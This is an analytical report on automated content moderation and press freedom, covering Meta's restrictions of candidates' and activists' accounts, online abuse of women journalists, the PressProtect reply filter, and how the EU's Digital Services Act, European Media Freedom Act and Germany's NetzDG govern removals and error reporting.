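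Prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. This is a reasonable suspicion but not proof of bias. If ten unrelated errors were equally likely to hit either candidate, at least eight would hit the same one about 11% of the time. Errors can also be related, because one bug can restrict dozens of posts from the same account. But even a technical error can be unequal treatment if it restricts one candidate and nobody fixes it before the vote. To distinguish bias from chance, the court would need a list of every restriction on both campaigns, with its cause and duration, and the number of posts each campaign published.

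Meta's offer of human review within two hours suggests that it did not trust its automatic restrictions without human checks during an election. But the offer covered the advertising accounts of presidential campaigns, so an activist or local reporter whose account Meta restricted in the same week would have had no such guarantee.

On October 14, federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into takedowns of accounts that was not limited to the two candidates. A week later, they filed a civil suit against Meta over what they called arbitrary blocks and restrictions.

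### The takedowns Repro Uncensored counted

Repro Uncensored is a group that tracks online censorship, especially of information about reproductive health. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The increase, from about 18 a month to about 110, coincides with Meta's move to language models.

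The two totals don't establish that language models were responsible, though the timing is suggestive. They don't show which system took down each account, how many accounts had broken a rule or how many Meta later restored. In the No Kings case, for example, Meta suspended an activist account at a politically sensitive moment and blamed a security system. As with other collected cases, the totals also depend on how many people report to the group. If four times as many people were reporting in 2026, the monthly rate per person would have risen by only about 55%.

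Monitors also saw a surge in restrictions on Facebook and Instagram accounts around political events in Brazil, Turkey, the EU and the United States. These events bring more posts, more reports from opponents and more bursts of unusual behaviour, so restrictions would probably rise even if the software stayed the same. Comparing similar events before and after March 2026 would help show whether the new systems made a difference.

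Disabling an account is more serious than removing a post, because it takes down everything the owner has published and usually their means of telling followers what happened. The Oversight Board has agreed to review, for the first time, Meta's approach to disabling accounts, which could produce case histories like those that exist for single posts.

### What outsiders still can't see

In October 2026, the research organization ISD reported that platforms were increasingly replacing human oversight with automated and crowdsourced systems. It found that the platforms had disclosed little about how these systems work or are tested. Wallace quotes ISD's judgement that depending mainly on them in a fast-moving election is "an untested proposition".

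The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that platforms should tell users why their content was removed and whether a person or a machine made the decision. EU law already requires platforms to publish some information about automated decisions, but most of the activists in the disputes of 2026 live outside the EU.

In April 2020, when the pandemic sent many human moderators home, EFF argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026 it had given up on automated moderation being temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, York and McSherry (2026) press companies and lawmakers to make it transparent and easy to appeal.

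## PressProtect: a toxicity filter that journalists control

Transparency and appeals help people whose posts a platform removes, but journalists are also harmed by the threats and insults that platforms leave up, which push some of them to write less or stop altogether. A platform that loosens its filters to avoid removing a reporter's quotations may leave more threats in the replies to her next story. PressProtect, a prototype for Twitter (now X), partly avoids this conflict by hiding abusive replies only from the journalist who receives them.

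### How abuse silences journalists

In 2020, 73% of the women journalists who answered a survey for UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists said they had experienced online violence in their work. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a repeat of the survey for UN Women, the UN's gender equality agency. It analyses answers from 641 women in 119 countries, mostly journalists, activists and human rights defenders. "Online violence" included threats, harassment, surveillance, faked sexual images and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

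Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) published a second part of *Tipping point*, about the effects of the abuse. The two parts allow a comparison over five years.

| Women journalists and media workers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced online violence in their work | 73% | 75% |
| Linked offline attacks, abuse or harassment to it | 20% | 42% |
| Censored themselves on social media | 30% | 45% |
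| Reported online violence to the police | 11% | 22% |
| Took legal action | 8% | 14% |

In 2025, 22% of the journalists also censored themselves at work. A quarter had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression related to the abuse. (UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026) counts all of them as diagnosed.) Among human rights defenders and activists, 72% had experienced online violence and 43% censored themselves on social media.

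These percentages don't apply to women journalists in general. The researchers sent the survey through press safety and gender equality groups, and people passed it on to colleagues, so it probably reached many women with a reason to care about the subject. The rise in self-censorship would be too large to be chance in a random sample, but a change in who answered could explain part of it. The survey also doesn't measure how much of the abuse platforms should have removed, since some of it arrived by email or private message.

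*The Chilling* (2025), a study of journalists' conversations on social media, found that they delayed their replies after toxic responses. Some may have been waiting for tempers to cool, and a delay is much less serious than resigning. One respondent to the UN Women survey, a journalist and community organizer, resigned in December 2023 because she couldn't cope with the pressure, and was living on rice porridge.

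### Why journalists avoid blocking

For *PressProtect*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) first interviewed eight journalists who had experienced online harassment. They recruited them in August 2022 through the Asian American Journalists Association's convention. Seven were women, and none had more than nine years' experience.

All eight journalists considered Twitter the most important platform for their work. They used it to find sources, follow the news and promote their stories, so they couldn't easily leave. Five had blocked or muted people there, but three of them rarely did.

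The journalists had several reasons for being reluctant to block people. Twitter shows people that someone has blocked them, and one journalist thought this would tell attackers they had upset her. Others worried that readers would accuse them of censorship, or felt that even hostile readers should be able to see a journalist's work. Blocking also does little against a crowd, because each insult may come from a different account. Some tools block accounts in bulk, such as all those with few followers, but these can also block friendly readers and possible sources. Colleagues had harassed two of the journalists, who couldn't block them without hurting their own careers.

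X has since weakened blocking so that people can still see the public posts of someone who has blocked them. This removes the objection about access to a journalist's work, but it makes blocking less useful against a stalker.

The researchers then showed each journalist ten abusive tweets that a prominent reporter had received. Journalists could leave each tweet in view, move it to something like a spam folder, or remove it from view. Seven of the eight removed sexually explicit language about a journalist, and six moved at least one tweet to the folder. Two said they would want to see comments about the story, even rude ones.

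### Sorting replies by relevance and toxicity

PressProtect follows these preferences. For tweets in which a journalist links to a story, it rates each reply on toxicity and relevance. It counts a reply as toxic if Perspective scores it at 0.5 or more. GPT-3.5 rates relevance from 1 to 5 based on the text of the article and the reply, and PressProtect treats 3 or more as relevant.

| Type of reply | Example from the study | Where the journalist finds it |
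|---|---|---|
| Relevant, not toxic | A reader points out a wrong term for an illness | At the top of the page |
| Irrelevant, not toxic | "Geez" | Lower on the same page |
| Relevant, toxic | "This is such a stupid ruling." | Behind a "Show hidden replies" button |
| Irrelevant, toxic | A reader calls astrology as fake as climate change | Behind a further switch |

The third type gets its own page because an angry reader may have found a real mistake. Journalists can look there for such criticism without reading abuse unrelated to the story. The example in the table attacks a court's decision and insults nobody in the conversation, so a toxicity filter that deleted it would remove political criticism.

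PressProtect makes many errors. GPT-3.5 found 75% of the relevant replies in a hand-labelled set of 300, so it would misfile about a quarter of them as irrelevant. Han and colleagues also tested Perspective on 5,000 comments from Twitter. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 66% of the toxic comments, and 58% of the comments it flagged were toxic. These figures and its overall accuracy of 70% imply that it wrongly flagged about 28% of the acceptable comments.

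If a story got 1,000 replies and 200 were toxic, PressProtect would, at those rates, hide 132 toxic replies and 224 acceptable ones. The main page would still contain 68 toxic replies out of 644, or about 11%, compared with 20% without the filter. The journalist would see about a third of the abuse, but most of the hidden replies would be acceptable.

### What a false positive costs

A platform that deleted replies at this error rate would remove 224 acceptable ones for everyone, and might also give their authors strikes. PressProtect leaves them all on Twitter, where other people can still read and answer them. The authors get no penalty, and the journalist can open the replies whenever she likes.

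Someone whose reply is filtered does lose the journalist's attention, at least until the journalist looks at it. They never learn this, because PressProtect works only on the journalist's side. This secrecy is useful against attackers, who would take a block as a sign of success, but an honest critic might reword a reply if they knew the journalist hadn't seen it.

Perspective's biases also affect whose replies the journalist is likely to read. Because it tended to overrate the toxicity of African American English and some identity terms, a Black reader's objection to a story's account of racism may be more likely than other readers' replies to be hidden behind the button. If the journalist seldom opens the hidden replies, she may conclude that few readers objected.

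Eight journalists tried PressProtect in sessions of 20 to 45 minutes. Two of them had also taken part in the interviews, so the project involved 14 people in total. Seven looked at replies to their own tweets, and one looked at replies to a colleague's. All eight thought the option would benefit many journalists, and several liked having more categories than the usual two, acceptable and harmful. They all expected an automated tool to make mistakes. Five thought the errors were an acceptable trade-off, and one of them compared the hidden replies to the quarantine folder for email at work.

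Another participant said that even a polite, relevant reply on Twitter had very little value, so not much would be lost if the filter hid it. Several participants had lost faith in the site since Elon Musk bought it. Journalists might worry more about errors on a platform where replies regularly bring them tips. The participants were also judging only their own losses. The study didn't ask the readers whose replies PressProtect had hidden whether they thought the trade-off was fair.

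The participants had different ideas of what counts as toxic, and five wanted to adjust the filter to suit themselves. This is probably the strongest argument for giving readers control, because a personal filter only has to suit one reader, while a platform that deletes comments has to settle such differences for everyone. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* reports that raters disagreed about the toxicity of 85% of the comments in the larger collection that the 5,000 test comments came from.

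The trial can't show whether PressProtect would keep journalists online, because nobody used it for more than one sitting and the researchers didn't compare it with a simpler filter. All the participants had worked for major newsrooms, which can offer more help than a freelancer gets. Han and colleagues had planned to connect PressProtect to Twitter, but within weeks the company made access to its data too expensive. Tools like this depend on the platform's cooperation, and the same change disabled Block Party, a popular anti-harassment tool, and TRFilter, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation had built for journalists.

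### Threats among the hidden replies

Five of the eight participants worried about missing a threat to their physical safety. UNESCO counted 455 journalists killed for their work or on the job between 2016 and 2021, so journalists can't dismiss every threat. One participant said they would stop using PressProtect because they needed to see everything at some point. Even correct filtering was a problem for this journalist, because it would hide a real death threat along with the insults.

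Han and colleagues attribute this gap to Perspective, which they say doesn't separate threats from other abuse. But Perspective did offer a separate threat score, which PressProtect could have used to put a warning on threatening replies. Even a perfect warning would not have solved the problem of another participant, who had faced government-backed harassment and found being watched in public frightening whatever the messages said. This journalist stopped talking to people on Twitter and felt "like a bot promoting stories".

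### Quarantine for everyone

PEN America, a US free expression group, wants platforms to offer something similar to all users. Its proposal, written with Consumer Reports, describes a filter that detects possible abuse in a user's replies, feeds and private messages and moves it to one page. The user can read it, ignore it or ask a trusted friend to go through it. The page also lets users release harmless messages, block senders and report abuse to the platform. The system keeps a copy as evidence in case the abuser deletes the original.

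PEN America argues that letting users tighten their own filters protects free expression better than stricter moderation does, because those users restrict only what they see. The idea comes from a 2015 book by the journalist Sarah Jeong. She later quit an editorial position at The New York Times after heavy harassment, and wrote that she wasn't sure which was more unsettling, "getting a death threat and seeing it, or not seeing it".

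Abuse is harder to filter than spam. A spam account usually sends nothing else, so the sender's address is good evidence. One study of Reddit found that only 2.9% of the comments by accounts that engaged in abuse were toxic, so a filter has to rely mostly on the words. Some abuse contains no words, such as the pictures of empty egg cartons that trolls send women journalists to mock them for not having children.

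Checking for mistakes is also more painful than it is with a spam filter. Andrew Losowsky of Vox Media remembers searching early spam folders for lost messages among advertisements for fake Viagra. A journalist who searches a quarantine folder for a source's wrongly hidden message has to read the abuse that the filter was supposed to spare her. PEN America suggests having a friend or employer check instead, which moves the burden to someone the abuse doesn't target, but a freelancer may have nobody to ask.

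PEN America points to existing features on Twitch, Reddit and YouTube as partial models. Their popularity shows that people who receive abuse want filters. Twitch told PEN America that 80% of its channels use its automatic moderation tools. But these features hide a flagged comment from everyone until the channel's owner or a moderator approves it, so the public still can't see comments flagged by mistake.

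This matters most when the person in control is powerful. Four participants in the PressProtect trial thought that politicians, celebrities or influencers could use it too. A minister who used it would see less criticism, though the public could still read it, whereas holding back comments on a YouTube channel could keep the criticism from the public as well. *The Chilling* suggests another option with a similar risk, letting only users with a sufficiently civil record engage with a journalist's audience. If Perspective supplied the scores, people who often quote abuse to condemn it could be excluded.

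Hiding a post from its target doesn't prevent harm that can happen without her reading it. If someone publishes her home address, strangers can still go there, and a false accusation can still cost her work. Other women who read the abuse may decide to keep quiet. Two of the journalists Han and colleagues interviewed also felt responsible for correcting false claims under their posts, which they can't do if a filter hides those claims from them. PEN America therefore wants platforms to keep removing posts that break their rules and to offer quarantine as well.

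Neither tool affects how a platform treats a journalist's own posts. The woman who shared a screenshot of a rape threat in 2023 would still have lost her post under Instagram's rules if a private filter had hidden the original message from her. Attackers can also mass-report a journalist's posts to get them removed. A filter on her incoming replies would hide their insults from her but would not stop their reports.

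## European law and the human-rights test for removals

When a platform removes a journalist's post, she needs rules that bind the platform. International human rights law provides a test of whether a removal was justified, and two recent European Union laws regulate how platforms treat people whose posts they remove.

### A test written for governments

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets these conditions:

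- Legality: a law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know in advance what they may not say.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- Necessity and proportionality: the restriction must serve that aim, no milder measure would do, and the harm to speech must not outweigh the benefit.

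Suppose a government ordered websites to delete every comment that scored above 0.7 for toxicity. The order would fail on legality, because writers can't know a comment's score in advance and the score can change when the developer retrains the model. Stopping threats is a legitimate aim, but sparing readers from rudeness is hard to justify as one. The order would probably fail on necessity too, since websites could instead hide rude comments behind a button, as PressProtect does.

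Only governments signed the Covenant. David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert (Special Rapporteur) on freedom of expression, addressed this gap in a 2018 report to the Human Rights Council. He relied on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid harming human rights and repair the harm they cause. He concluded that platforms should build human rights standards into their terms of service. In a 2019 report on online hate speech, he accepted that companies don't have the obligations of governments, but argued that they are influential enough that they should ask the same questions before restricting speech. He said they should define hate speech clearly, consider measures short of deletion, such as showing a post to fewer people, and explain in advance why any of their rules are stricter than human rights law.

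The Oversight Board applies this test to Meta, and it was on grounds of necessity that it rejected the ban on "shaheed".

Platforms can object that they are private editors. A newspaper may refuse a letter for any reason, and a forum for bereaved parents may ban jokes about death. The US Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the majority treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as constitutionally protected expression. The human-rights test also fits ordinary moderation badly. Few people would want Facebook to have to prove that each spam removal was necessary to protect public order, and no company could weigh proportionality individually for millions of posts a day.

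The objection is much stronger for a small forum than for a platform that a reporter relies on to reach their whole audience. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a middle position in 2021, holding that Facebook may set rules stricter than the law but must tell users about a removal, give the reason and let them respond before it decides again. EU law similarly regulates the procedure and mostly leaves the content of the rules to the platforms.

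### Filtering as prior restraint

Many legal systems treat censorship before publication, or prior restraint, as worse than punishment afterwards. A censor reads everything, including texts nobody would have complained about. The author can't publish while the dispute goes on, and readers don't learn what they missed. Emma Llansó, a digital rights lawyer, argued in *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem* (2020) that filters share these features, so making them more accurate would not remove the objection to prior restraint.

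The argument that filtering is censorship before publication is strongest when a government requires the filtering. Kaye warned in 2018 that laws requiring platforms to filter proactively would probably amount to such censorship. The argument is weaker when a company filters by choice, because the legal doctrine restrains governments. Much filtering also happens after publication. Meta's software, for example, deleted the Colombian police cartoon sixteen months after the user posted it. And if a platform waits for a court before it removes a death threat, the target remains exposed to it in the meantime.

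In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Poland's challenge to a copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms screen uploads. The Court accepted that such screening restricts free expression, but upheld the rule because it came with safeguards. It added that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. A toxicity filter would have trouble meeting that standard for posts that quote abuse, since they contain the same words as the abuse itself. However, the ruling concerned screening that results from a law, so it doesn't directly limit filters that platforms choose to run.

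### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It forbids EU governments to make platforms monitor everything their users post, and it obliges platforms to apply their own rules with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism. A user whose post disappears can rely on these duties:

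- Under Article 17, the platform must give the user its reasons. It must name the rule or law and the facts it relied on, and disclose whether software found the post or made the decision. This duty also covers demotion, so secret shadowbanning is generally unlawful in the EU.
- Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it to software alone.
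- Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days, and its decision isn't binding, but the platform must cooperate in good faith.
- Under Articles 15 and 42, the platform must publish figures on the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by EU language.

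The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaches.

The complaint rule limits Meta's plan to let language models take over most reviews, at least for complaints in the EU. A model may still sort complaints and suggest an answer. The Act doesn't specify how closely a person must review each complaint, and Meta's median decision time of 0.9 hours could reflect either a careful review or a cursory one.

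News publishers who filter readers' comments are mostly exempt from the rules on complaints and out-of-court disputes, because the Act does not normally count a comment section as an online platform if it is only a minor feature of a news site.

### A day's warning for the media

Most of the EU's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) has applied since August 8, 2025. Article 18 covers platforms that carry media content and have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before removing a recognized media outlet's post for breaking the platform's own rules, or making the post less visible, such a platform must send the outlet its reasons and give it 24 hours to reply. The post stays up in the meantime, which largely answers the prior-restraint objection, but the platform can still remove it after reading the reply.

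The exceptions are broad. A platform need not wait if it is acting on:

- its legal duties concerning illegal content
- its duty to protect children
- its duty under the DSA to reduce "systemic risks", which include risks to elections, public health and civic debate
- its duties under EU broadcasting law, which requires video-sharing platforms to protect the public from incitement to hatred or violence and from terrorist content

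In an officially recognized crisis, the platform may also allow less than 24 hours.

These exceptions overlap heavily with the rules on hate speech and dangerous organizations, under which Meta has often removed reporting by mistake. A platform could say that its hate speech filter reduces systemic risks and so remove a reporter's quotation immediately. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether the law permits that.

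An outlet has to declare that it qualifies. To qualify, it must be editorially independent of governments and political parties, answer to a media regulator or a recognized press council, and check any AI-generated material before publishing it. *Article 18 ‘Media privilege’*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that a platform with reasonable doubts about whether an outlet answers to a regulator or press council must ask that body. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) add that platforms should not reject an outlet because its posts break their rules.

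The guidelines count freelancers as media if they publish professionally, but the conditions are harder for freelancers to meet. For example, they must publish their legal names and contact details, which is a serious drawback for those who receive threats.

Some critics fear that propaganda outlets will use the declaration to protect false stories, so the Commission encourages platforms to let fact-checkers flag doubtful declarations. Others object that the privilege protects one profession, although the right to free expression belongs to everyone. The UN committee that interprets the Covenant wrote in 2011 that bloggers and others who publish their own work share the function of journalism.

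### A reporter and a campaigner with the same quotation

Suppose a reporter at a Slovak news site and a volunteer who documents attacks on Roma both post a politician's slur on Instagram to condemn it, and a filter scores both posts as hate speech.

| | Reporter, on her site's declared account | Volunteer, on her own account |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | Reasons and 24 hours to reply, unless Instagram relies on an exception | Nothing |
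| On removal | Notice of the decision | Reasons, including any use of software |
| Complaint to Instagram | Priority treatment, with human supervision | Ordinary treatment, with human supervision |
| If that fails | Talks with Instagram about repeated removals, or an outside dispute body | An outside dispute body |

The reporter's editor can tell Instagram within the hour that the slur is a quotation, and if Instagram agrees, no reader notices the problem. The volunteer can make the same point only after her post has been removed. If the second reviewer repeats the mistake, as happened to the Indigenous artist, the volunteer can appeal to an outside body, but the story will probably be old by the time it rules.

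If the reporter had used her personal account, the site's declaration probably wouldn't have helped her. The volunteer is unlikely to qualify as media, because the guidelines' criteria include a professional activity whose main purpose is publishing. An organization that regularly publishes edited reports might qualify if it joined a press council. Neither law would have helped the newspaper in Hyderabad or most of the Palestinian journalists whose accounts Meta suspended, because both protect only users and media with a connection to the EU.

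### What companies count as an error

The DSA doesn't define an error. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counted an automated action as an error if the company later reversed it. The error rate for unpaid posts in the first half of 2025 ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It was 6.0% in Romanian, 18.5% in German and 20.3% in Dutch.

These rates don't necessarily mean the software is worse at Maltese than at Slovenian, because they also depend on how often users complain. Suppose Facebook's software removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages and is wrong about 200 in each. If users contest 30% of the mistakes in one language and 90% in the other, and always win, the published rates will be 6% and 18%.

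Davy, an Oxford researcher who used to work on platform safety, gives a real example of the same difficulty in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Wrongful removals had evidently increased, but nobody outside Meta could calculate by how much. Davy argues that companies should publish both precision and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts they catch.

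A common template now requires both. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first results, for the second half of 2025. The last column below is calculated from the other three, assuming each company measured them on the same posts.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tested posts that broke the rules |
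|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, except advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Nearly every post in TikTok's test must have broken the platform's rules. A recall of 93.8% means that the software missed 6.2% of the rule-breaking posts, and a precision of 97.6% means that its wrong flags equalled about 2.3% of the number of rule-breaking posts, so its mistakes equalled about 8.5% of that number in total. An accuracy of 91.8% means 82 mistakes per 1,000 posts tested. Since 82 is 8.5% of about 964, about 964 of every 1,000 posts tested must have broken the rules.

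High precision is easy to achieve on such a sample, since almost any flag will be right. TikTok probably tested posts that were already under suspicion, while Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts. Facebook's 96% may therefore be more impressive than TikTok's 97.6%. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same sample, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 89%.

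The accuracy of Facebook's moderation software rounds to 100% because almost all posts are acceptable, but the software missed almost half of what it should have caught. Its precision implies that about 4% of its automated actions were wrong, whereas Meta has said that about one in ten of all its removals in one quarter of 2025 were errors.

A company can also change its figures by changing its definition. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Accuracy for the next six months, the first period reported under the common template, was 91.8%. A new way of measuring is a much more likely explanation for the drop than a tenfold increase in TikTok's error rate.

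Only some platforms published these results by language. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about LinkedIn. They say in one place that it covered 22 languages, but in another they criticize it for reporting by country.

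The Act doesn't require separate error rates for news reports, counter-speech or posts by activists, and removals under a rule like the old "shaheed" ban would still count as correct.

### Reasons that leave out the software

Platforms must also send a statement of their reasons for each removal, without personal details, to a public database. The eight largest social networks submitted 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

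The statements are least reliable about whether a machine made the decision, which matters most here. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, though the decisions often came on the same day as the post. X reported 20.9 million actions under its own rules but sent the database only about 220,000 statements, all about illegal content.

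A researcher therefore can't use the database to find out how often X's software removes criticism. X reports that it trains its abuse model on past violations and, depending on the model's record, lets it act alone in some cases. An earlier study of 439 million statements, *Trading nuance for scale?*, found that platforms automated the vast majority of decisions. It also criticized the database for having no data on language, which researchers would need to look for a gap like the one between Arabic and Hebrew.

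In April 2025 the German civil rights group GFF (2025) filed a complaint with the Irish regulator on behalf of Patrick Kelleher, a Facebook user, alleging that Meta had breached its duty to explain its decisions because the reasons it gave were inadequate. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence. Users who quote abuse to condemn it need to be able to explain that when they appeal.

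### Rulings that Meta rarely follows

Hughes (2026) points out in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that Article 21 requires dispute bodies to be impartial and to charge users little or nothing. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, which overturned 22 of the 36 removals (61%) it could examine under rules on dangerous organizations, compared with 52% for removals of all kinds, but the sample is small.

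*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a Berlin dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. Two of the five writers work for User Rights. Dispute bodies also have an interest in attracting complainants, because platforms pay their fees. The 84.4% includes cases that the user won because the platform sent no material. In the cases that User Rights judged on their substance, the figure was 72.1%.

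Users who win a case often see no change. TikTok ended up treating the post as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta did so in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of those against Meta. These shares are lower partly because they include cases that users deserved to lose.

Suspended accounts are even harder to recover. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the relevant post in fewer than 100. Across all platforms, the centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions it could examine. In the other cases it could only rule for the user by default, and an activist who wins this way still does not get her account back.

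The Media Freedom Act is too new for similar figures. *Lost and found* (Bergmann, 2026) described how, six months after the Act took effect, outlets could declare themselves to platforms. Bergmann works for the European Broadcasting Union, which campaigns for better access to the scheme. He praised Meta for letting an outlet register all its accounts at once. YouTube required a separate declaration for each account, TikTok required a Word document by email, X used a Google form, and Snapchat offered no way to declare. Outlets often couldn't find the forms without a direct link.

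The Act also requires platforms to report each year on their restrictions of media content, and Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists such a report for Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders would need to know how many planned removals platforms dropped after a reply, and how often they used an exception to skip the warning, to judge whether the 24-hour rule protects journalism.

### Do legal deadlines cause over-removal?

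Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018, required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful content within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to handle complaints properly risked fines of up to €50 million.

Critics predicted that platforms would delete anything doubtful, because the law punished them for leaving unlawful posts up but not for removing lawful ones. For example, if a company expects leaving up an unlawful post to cost it 100 times as much as removing a lawful one, it saves money by deleting every post with more than about a 1% chance of being unlawful. In practice the incentive was weaker, because the fines were for systematic failures, not single mistakes.

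Within days of the law taking full effect, Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had parodied a far-right politician's anti-Muslim tweet. The case became a standard example of over-removal, although Twitter may have acted under its own rules rather than the law.

The platforms' first reports did not bear out the most extreme prediction. Echikson and Knodt (2018) collected them in *Germany's NetzDG*.

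| January to June 2018 | Items reported under the law | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |

Platforms rejected most complaints, so they weren't deleting everything that users reported. But the rates don't measure how many of the removed posts were lawful. Facebook's total was tiny partly because its complaint form was hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for underreporting complaints. Platforms also checked posts against their own rules first, so many removals that the law may have encouraged never appeared in these figures.

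*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, measured lawful deletions more directly. Legal experts assessed comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three countries. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted comments on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube were lawful. In Sweden, which had no comparable deadline, 94.6% were lawful on both platforms. In France, 92.1% were lawful on Facebook and 87.5% on YouTube. The German figures are the highest, as the critics would expect, but the Swedish figures show that platforms and page owners mostly delete lawful comments even without such a deadline. Many of these comments were probably spam or plain insults, and some may have been deleted by their own authors.

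This kind of comparison can't isolate the effect of the German law, because the countries also differ in their criminal law and their users. The deadline gave platforms a reason to remove too much, and some may well have done so, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a planned 24-hour deadline for removing hateful content because the threat of heavy fines would encourage platforms to remove posts whether or not they were clearly unlawful.

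The DSA replaced most of the German law in 2024. It sets no fixed deadline for ordinary complaints about illegal content, but requires platforms to decide on them promptly, carefully and not arbitrarily. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 654,000 such complaints from users in the EU. It removed the content under its own rules in 19% of cases and restricted it as illegal in less than 1%. The median response time was 9.2 hours.

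In the same six months, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms rather than to act on legal complaints, according to the European Commission. A deadline for illegal content could have distorted the remaining 1% directly. It may also have influenced the terms, since a company can avoid difficult legal judgments by banning more than the law does.
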